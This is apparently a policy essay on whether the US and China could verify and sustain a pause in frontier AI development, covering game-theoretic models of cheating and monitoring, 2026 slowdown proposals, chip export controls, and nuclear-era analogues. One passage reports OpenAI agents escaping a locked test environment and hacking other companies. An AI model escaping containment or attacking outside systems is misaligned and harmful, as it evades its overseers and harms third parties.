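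Talks on AI safety already raise the same difficulty. Former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but also a reason for China to reveal little. A state that expects sabotage has even more reason for secrecy, since an attacker could use an accurate list of its data centres to choose targets.

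If chips like those proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could prove that they had not been used in a large training run, without disclosing anything else, inspectors could verify the agreement while learning much less. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and inspectors would still have to check older chips.

### The gain from pausing and the temptation to cheat

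Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long an inspected pause could last. In the model, a leader and a follower both want to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. Those methods supply 81 per cent of its progress at first, but their contribution falls to zero as the gap closes. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months rather than six to catch up.

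A joint pause makes both countries safer because safety research continues while capability stops advancing. If both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. A joint pause of 12 months lowers it to 27 per cent, and one of 24 months lowers it to 7 per cent. The leader could cut the risk to 29 per cent by pausing alone for 12 months, but after that the follower would overtake it.

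These reductions depend on the generous assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If both countries continue until they finish, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent in a race and still 79 per cent after a 24-month joint pause.

Gan then asks whether the countries would keep such an agreement, using a simpler game with its own, milder risks. Gan starts with the leader's payoff.

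| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In a two-country model, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. The countries split control equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause therefore gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a successful secret advance gives 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race.

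Inspections make cheating risky. If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country resumes its own programme and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheating country gets 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating has no advantage once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

The time available is the response window, *w*, which for a cheating follower is how long it needs to catch the paused leader, minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. If inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of doing so within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence then requires

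*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*,

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. A shorter window calls for more intensive monitoring.

Each country must also gain at least as much from cooperating as it loses to monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by only 1.5, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

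### Why the response window shrinks

The countries stop improving their AI during the pause but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and closes the same gap faster. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader, compared with 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months after two. The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but they would cost more than either country gained from the agreement.

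Changing one assumption at a time gives these results for a proposed pause of 36 months:

| Assumption | How long cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| **Gan's main example** | Through month 18.9 |
| **Both countries do the same verified safety research** | Through month 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | Through month 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Not even at the start |
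| **The leader needs two months to restart** | Through month 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | Through month 10.9 |
| **The follower has as much compute as the leader** | Not even at the start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes honest cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without helping a side that cheats. By 31.8 months, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a side that cheated could catch up. The game no longer applies at that point, so the figure does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

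All these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking window is more robust than any date because it appears in every variation where a country has time to respond at all, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. Gan treats that growth as given, though governments could agree to limit it. The argument that armed forces can safely buy chips as long as they don't use them dangerously has a gap, because every chip added during a pause leaves the other side less time to respond to cheating.

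Affordable monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation. Inspections turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country does better to hold back if it expects its rival to keep the agreement, but does better to advance if it expects its rival to cheat. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium.

At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A rational government with Gan's payoffs has no reason to try, but one that misjudged the odds might. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for, even at the start of the pause.

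Coe and Vaynman's argument makes the outlook worse, because Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up and leaves out the harm a country may suffer by exposing its secrets. If that harm were as large as the direct cost, the total cost would double, and cooperation would be impossible from the beginning.

Gan also tries the much higher risks from the takeoff calculations, where racing from the start of the pause brings an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and completing the pause brings 2.3 per cent. The leader would then rather let a cheat get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. Greater danger gives states a stronger reason to sign an agreement, but it can also make them less willing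 to enforce it by racing, so they would need some other penalty, such as sanctions or sabotage.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026 the demand for an agreement came largely from people who build AI. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, and did not demand an immediate slowdown. Signing the letter therefore did not commit them to stop racing.

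A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. OpenAI held back from training out of caution, without an inspector forcing it to. But it did so after an accident, and a company that pauses doesn't have to fear conquest, as a state may.

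Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of development, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace.

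Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A law that binds only American companies does not remove this fear of falling behind, which drives the racing argument. Gan's model suggests that such a law could backfire. When the follower is racing, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and lets the follower catch up. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader gives 5 per cent of its compute to making AI more capable and 25 per cent to safety, the chance falls to 41 per cent. These figures, like the others in the model, are hypothetical, but they show that the design of a domestic speed limit could matter as much as its strictness.

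Other critics object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. This is a good reason to have someone else police the industry, but it doesn't show that the proposed rules are bad.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September plan, but that policymakers' reactions were mixed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals. The White House has moved some way towards one of these proposals, embedded evaluators. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the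 whole industry.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a further exchange by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said some experts considered the steps important.

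The American and Chinese governments use different names for their talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them an "AI Dialogue". President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name does not show that the countries are negotiating limits on superintelligence as researchers use the word.

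By 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as established. He said it was meant to prevent misunderstandings and the channel would let either side warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Such a channel could help after an accident, or when a government can't tell a technical fault from sabotage. Neither side could use it to verify a pause, because a country that is cheating will not report itself.

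Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation. Trump opposed global regulation of AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States is therefore open to dealing with China directly but opposes worldwide rules, while China publicly favours coordination on safety.

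Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of the announced measures limits chips or training runs, or gives inspectors access to data centres.

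BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. In Gan's model, such controls affect an agreement in two opposing ways. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the time it needs to catch up, which gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. But a follower that expects to do badly in an open race also gets a smaller share of control under the agreement, which makes cheating more tempting. If the leader's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent, cooperation can be sustained only through month 10.8 instead of 18.9, and at 60 per cent only through month 2.9.

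## Whether a shortage of chips encourages restraint or haste

Export controls have some of the effect of a negotiated agreement, because they leave one side with fewer chips. A government short of chips might hesitate to use them for a dangerous project. It might also hurry, either because its lead won't last or because it fears it will never catch up.

### Who has the chips

Demand for AI chips still exceeds what TSMC can make, even though factories produce far more computing power every year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the growth was roughly sixfold. Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, explains that shortages recur because demand for chips rises and falls, which makes manufacturers wary of spending heavily on new capacity. They then cannot meet demand when it booms, as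 happened with personal computers in 1994 and 1995.

In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60 per cent of this computing power and that Google's and Amazon's supplied most of the rest. Google's share is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

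The main difficulty for Huawei, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia, is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes, so Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures suggests that Huawei will then produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Chinese chips also come with buggy, badly documented software, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the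 West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips when they can get them.

Older chips need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly a third of the world average in January. Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the American data centre that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks as the world's largest. Broadcom shipped chips with about 25 times Horinger's computing capacity in three months.

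### What China can buy, rent and smuggle

China also gets foreign chips, and American policy on these sales changed several times in 2026. Until January, officials presumed they would refuse applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now judge each application separately. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and exporters must show that the orders won't use up factory capacity that American customers need.

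Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Exporters had asked to ship 3.4 million. For comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

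The Chinese government, however, restricted imports. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them. This is evidence against the view that China is racing as fast as it can, because a government desperate for computing power would be unlikely to turn it away. Beijing may care more about building an industry that Washington can't cut off. That would suggest a long competition, in which China accepts being weaker for now to become less dependent.

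Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance confirmed in May 2026 that exporters needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, but those companies could still use chips owned by others over the internet. A new rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to close this gap (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries now have to identify their users, and exporters need extra licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the government considers these five countries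 unusually likely to let chips through to others.

Some controls have loosened. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, notes that the Commerce Department has formally repealed a much broader licensing scheme from January 2025 and exempted American companies operating in the five countries.

Nobody knows exactly how many chips reach China illegally. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have got there, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be nearly nine times the power of the Horinger site, so smuggling would be very important even if the true figure were half that. American, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities are investigating what became of Nvidia chips sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting some to China. Tang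 reports that Donald Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the scarcity of chips in China depends partly on relations between the two governments.

### How far behind a shortage leaves a state

Suppose that two states' supplies of computing power both double every nine months. If one of them always gets half as much as the other, it reaches its rival's present level nine months late. More generally, its lag in months is

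9 × log₂(rival's supply / own supply).

A state limited to a tenth of its rival's chip supply is about two and a half years behind, and one limited to a hundredth is about five years behind.

But the amount of computing power needed for a given task is shrinking. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of achieving a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year.

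| Weaker state's share | How far behind it is in chips | How long until a given AI performance costs this fraction of today's price |
|---|---|---|
| **Half** | 9 months | 3 months |
| **A tenth** | 30 months | 11 months |
| **A hundredth** | 60 months | 22 months |

The last column assumes that the weaker state can use the same improvements as everyone else. The price is for running a model, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of training one. Multiplying the two rates would double-count cheaper computing, which is one reason AI performance gets cheaper.

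The effect of a chip shortage depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. If the danger is that one state will dominate another, the gap between them matters, and it lasts as long as the chips stay unequally divided. The gap even grows in absolute terms if both stocks grow at the same rate. For example, if both double in nine months, a leader with 10 million H100-equivalents and a follower with 1 million will then have 20 million and 2 million. If the danger is that somebody will lose control of a system at some fixed level of capability, a tenfold shortage may delay the weaker state by less than a year, and it does not delay the leader, who reaches that level first.

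Trump said in November that he would let Nvidia sell its current Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once the company had something better, as ChinaTechNews reports in *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). If supply kept doubling every nine months, a country that stayed two and a half years behind would have a tenth of the leader's computing power.

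### How scarcity could make states more careful

A state can't use the same chips for a dangerous project and for anything else at the same time. If the project needs 1 million H100-equivalents and the state has 2 million, the state would have to take half its computing power away from businesses, hospitals, intelligence analysts and less dangerous weapons programmes. The finance minister and most generals would probably object to this.

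The sacrifice is larger for the state with fewer chips. A project of this size would have used about 7 per cent of the world's AI computing power in January 2026, but China would have to fill a dozen sites like Horinger to run it on Huawei's chips. China's relative shortage of chips may be one reason why it has concentrated on applying AI and has shown little public sign of racing to superintelligence.

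This restraint weakens as supply grows. If the state's 2 million H100-equivalents doubled every nine months, the same project would take up a quarter of its computing power after nine months and only 5 per cent after two and a half years. Better algorithms would shrink the share further. Scarcity also does little to restrain leaders who expect the project to win them a decisive advantage, since they would regard almost any other use of the chips as less important.

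A chip shortage restrains some steps much more than others. Training and large-scale deployment take enormous numbers of chips, but delegating decisions to software can take very few. A government that wanted software to decide when to launch its missiles could probably run it on a handful of machines, even during a severe shortage.

Scarcity also affects what rivals can see. Large data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A state that has to gather most of its chips in one place is therefore easy to watch and threaten.

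Export controls give the weaker side a reason to hide its chips. A Chinese company that could buy chips openly might put them in one large data centre and publicize it. If it has to smuggle them or rent them abroad through intermediaries, it has good reason to scatter them and keep quiet. The United States may then know less about China's total than if it had sold the chips itself, and that would also make it harder to count them later under a treaty.

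### What happens when compute gets dearer

The price of compute affects safety as well as capability, because developers need chips for both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a contest in which each developer buys compute and divides it between the performance of its AI and the work of making it safe. A developer that spends *x* on performance and *y* on safety gets

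*p* = *Bx*^β

and

*s* = *Ay*^α / *p*^θ.

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so odds of 4 mean an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. α and β determine how much safety and performance improve with extra compute. The most important number, θ, determines how much harder an AI becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster that harms them all.

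When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the world safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times as much compute doubles both performance and safety. If compute became cheap enough for a developer to use four times as much for each, its odds of avoiding disaster would change by a factor of 2/2^θ. An 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster would fall to 74 per cent if θ were 1.5, but rise to 85 per cent if θ were 0.5. Scarcity therefore helps when θ is 1.5, because it holds back dangerous capabilities more than safety work, and does harm when θ is 0.5.

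Nobody has measured θ for the most capable systems. Jensen and colleagues point out that researchers know far less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. Anyone who thinks control methods will fail on much more capable AI should expect θ to be high and therefore welcome a shortage that affects everybody.

Export controls affect only one side. In the model, if one developer gets compute more cheaply than the others, a small advantage can make disaster more likely. An enormous advantage brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A moderate advantage might tempt a government to compete harder without making it feel secure.

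It also matters who gets the advantage. Where safety and performance compete strongly for resources, Jensen and colleagues find it better to subsidise the more productive developer than to help the other catch up, since evenly matched developers cut corners on safety. Subsidising a developer usually helps if it takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more careful. So an American official could not justify export controls merely by arguing that American companies are a little more careful than Chinese ones.

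Unlike subsidies, controls make compute more expensive for China without making it much cheaper for the United States, so they improve American safety mainly by reducing the pressure to compete. This works only if American leaders believe that the pressure has gone. Hundreds of thousands of licensed chips, an unknown number of smuggled ones, and talk of a race that either country could still win make that hard to believe.

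The developers in the model can't leave the contest, and they can't steal from, sabotage or attack each other. A real state that has fallen far behind may well consider all three.

### The commitment problem

War wastes lives and money, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which Rendall and colleagues cite, James Fearon gives several reasons why they might fail. One is the commitment problem. States sometimes can't make a bargain because one of them will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

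Shifts in power are the clearest cause of the problem. Two states might dispute something worth 100, where a war would cost each side 10. If the stronger state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, it can expect 60 from a war and its rival can expect 20. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 leaves both better off.

Now suppose that the rival is growing, and that in a few years the first state's chance of winning will be only 30 per cent. War would then be worth 20 to the first state and 60 to its rival, so the rival will not leave it more than 40. The rival may promise today to go on giving it 70, and may even mean it, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. The declining state does better to fight now for 60 than to wait for 40 at most. It has this motive whenever

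fall in its chance of winning > combined cost of war as a share of the prize.

In the example, the fall is 40 percentage points and the combined cost is 20 per cent. The calculation leaves out the benefits each side receives while it waits. In Fearon's own version, the rising state can offer compensation in advance, but no more than everything currently in dispute, which may not be enough if the shift is large and fast.

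The formula shows why nuclear weapons make preventive war so unattractive. A state's chance of winning can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so it should never start a war in which the two sides' combined losses would exceed the value of the prize. But if each side in the example would lose only 1 from sabotage, a fall of just over 2 points would justify it. The commitment problem is therefore more likely to lead nuclear powers to hacking and theft than to open war, as is the fear of a rival's superintelligence.

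The United States and China can each see themselves as the declining state. China may fear that export controls will work and leave it further behind in computing power than it would otherwise have been, while the United States may fear that its lead will shrink because the controls fail or Huawei improves faster than expected.

Neither government can easily reassure the other. The United States could promise not to use a future lead in AI to dominate China, but a later president could ignore that promise. Even Trump's offer to sell Blackwell chips has this weakness, because his term ends in January 2029 and the sales might not begin until about then. China could promise to keep American chips away from its armed forces, but Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, still thinks such chips could threaten American military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter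 to China's military, according to an expert*).

A state whose lead will fade has a reason to hurry, but it doesn't have to attack or race. If it is a year ahead, it could spend that year on safety work and still finish first. If it puts that work off, the lead may be gone before it starts. Two governments with the same fading lead might therefore do opposite things, one slowing down while it still can and the other pressing for dominance before its rival catches up.

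### Taiwan

Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. They see this as part of a long history of states going to war because they feared a rival's growing power.

An attack by China could affect the balance by stopping TSMC's factories, even if China did not capture them intact. Both countries would keep the chips they had, so the United States would still be far ahead, but most of the computing power it expects to have in a few years does not exist yet. At the present rate, two and a half years of uninterrupted growth would multiply its supply of new chips by ten. A Chinese leader who feared that the United States would be a greater threat in 2029 than in 2026 would have a reason to stop that growth.

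Export controls strengthen this motive by giving China less to lose. A country that buys millions of chips made in Taiwan has a stake in the factories there, whereas a country that can't buy them would mostly be depriving its rival if they stopped production. Selling China more chips would increase its stake, but it would also give China more capable AI and reduce the American lead. China also restricts chip imports itself, so Washington can't be sure that allowing more sales would work.

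None of this makes an invasion likely. It could bring war with a nuclear power and ruin trade that China depends on. A fall in China's relative computing power seems a small loss by comparison. Chinese leaders would have a much stronger motive to invade if they became convinced that AI would soon give the United States a decisive advantage.

### Uranium and the first atomic bombs

The United States has tried to keep a rival short of a strategic material before. In June 1944, it and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy as much of the world's uranium as they could. The most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was extraordinarily rich. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little uranium.

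The Soviet Union took four years, testing its first bomb in August 1949. It had found ore in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it controlled after the war. Much of this was poorer than the Congo's, but a government that wanted a bomb badly enough could make do with it. The shortage did cause some delay. Soviet scientists had trouble collecting enough uranium for their first reactor, which started up in December 1946, and one of them later estimated that a stock captured in Germany had saved about a year. The attempt to corner the uranium market probably prolonged the American nuclear monopoly by a year or two at most, far less than the decade or more that Groves had hoped for.

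Scarcity did not stop the United States from using its bombs in 1945. In July it had enough material for one test and two bombs, and it dropped both within four weeks of the test. If anything, the shortage counted against a harmless demonstration, because a failure in front of Japanese observers would have wasted one of very few weapons. Groves also wanted the second bomb to follow quickly so that Japan would think there were many more. A state with only a few powerful weapons may have good reason to use them quickly and to hide how few it has.

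A lack of bombs did not cause the restraint that followed either. Groves reported on 10 August that another would be ready in about a week, and President Truman ordered that nobody use it without his express permission. Japan surrendered before he had to decide whether to use it.

Scarcity probably mattered more over the next few years. The United States knew its nuclear monopoly would end, and the commitment problem gives a state in that position a motive for preventive war. But according to declassified American figures, its stockpile was only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that even a much larger atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. By the time the United States had hundreds of bombs, the Soviet Union had some too.

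Unlike the uranium in a bomb, chips are not used up. The chips that train a dangerous system can then run it, and can run a better one the next year, so a state with few chips doesn't have to save them for the right moment. Chips are also much harder to replace than uranium. Several countries had ore in the ground, while Huawei is still struggling to make 1 per cent of what Nvidia does. However, the computing needed for a given AI capability falls 13-fold a year, and the uranium needed for a bomb did not fall at anything like that rate. Groves underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could find. A government that relies on a shortage of AI chips could count its rival's chips correctly and still badly overestimate how many the rival needs.

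## What states did with their most dangerous nuclear and biological weapons

The restraint argument is about what a state could do but chooses not to, rather than what a shortage of chips prevents it from doing. Nuclear and biological weapons provide the longest record of such choices. The table sorts the main cases by how far each state went. Developing and testing a weapon corresponds roughly to training a dangerous AI system.

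| Case | What the state did | Where it held back |
|---|---|---|
| **First atomic bombs, 1942–45** | Built, tested and used them | Checked first whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere |
| **American hydrogen bomb, from 1950** | Built, tested and deployed it | Has never used it in war |
| **American biological weapons, to 1969** | Built and stockpiled them | Gave them up and destroyed the stocks |
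| **Soviet biological weapons, after 1972** | Developed and produced them in secret | No known use in war |
| **Project Pluto, 1957–64** | Built and ran the engine | Never flew the missile |
| **Soviet 100-megaton bomb, 1961** | Built it and tested a weaker version | Never tested it at full power |
| **Soviet "Dead Hand", from 1985** | Deployed a system to retaliate if its leaders were dead | Left the last decision to officers |
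| **Russian nuclear-powered weapons, from 2018** | Built and tested them | Has not used them in war |

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, American physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. It might start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea, and the reaction might spread until it burned the whole planet. This is the closest nuclear parallel to losing control of an AI system, because a single test could have caused the disaster without any war.

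Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Oppenheimer took the possibility of igniting the atmosphere to his superior, Arthur Compton, and that further calculations soon convinced the group, including Teller, that there was no danger. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if it releases energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946 and concluded, in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the energy losses always exceed the gains. At the worst temperatures, losses exceeded gains by a factor of only about 1.6, but no bomb then planned could reach those temperatures.

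*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) discusses a later published interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone had calculated such a figure. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large".

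Even so, the figure shows how cautious Compton thought he should be. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everybody amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. Under the earlier formula for mutual restraint, a state that stops at that risk must think disaster about 333,000 times as bad as winning is good. Amodei and Musk have both reportedly put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit, but their companies are still building more capable AI.

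The physicists took the danger seriously, but Ord criticises how they checked it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had good reason to want a reassuring answer. He thinks a separate team should have argued the case against going ahead. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954. American scientists predicted an explosion of 5 megatons, equal to 5 million tons of TNT, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted.

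The Manhattan Project also continued after its original purpose disappeared. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, captured documents showed that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. Fear of a German bomb was therefore not the only thing driving the United States, which was still at war with Japan and had another use for the weapon.

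Politics also set the date of the first nuclear test. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), General Groves insisted on 16 July 1945 because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. Groves delayed the test by only about an hour and a half to let a storm pass.

Ord also quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, on the same fear in Germany. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would remain under control. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star, though he also joked about it. This is weak evidence of restraint, because Speer had already told Hitler that the project offered little benefit, and Germany gave it a low priority for that reason.

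### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to argue about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The new weapon would use an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of hydrogen, and designers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding fuel.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, though the same report recommended making more atomic bombs and adapting them for the battlefield. The committee expected a hydrogen bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb, and six members wrote that the dangers to humanity "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviet Union used one,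 the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two committee members present, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect any test. This was a sensible proposal for a stag hunt, but it depended on states needing to test the bomb. The committee believed that nobody could be sure of a design without exploding it, so a state could not secretly acquire a bomb it trusted. Training a dangerous AI system does not produce a comparable signal for other states to detect.

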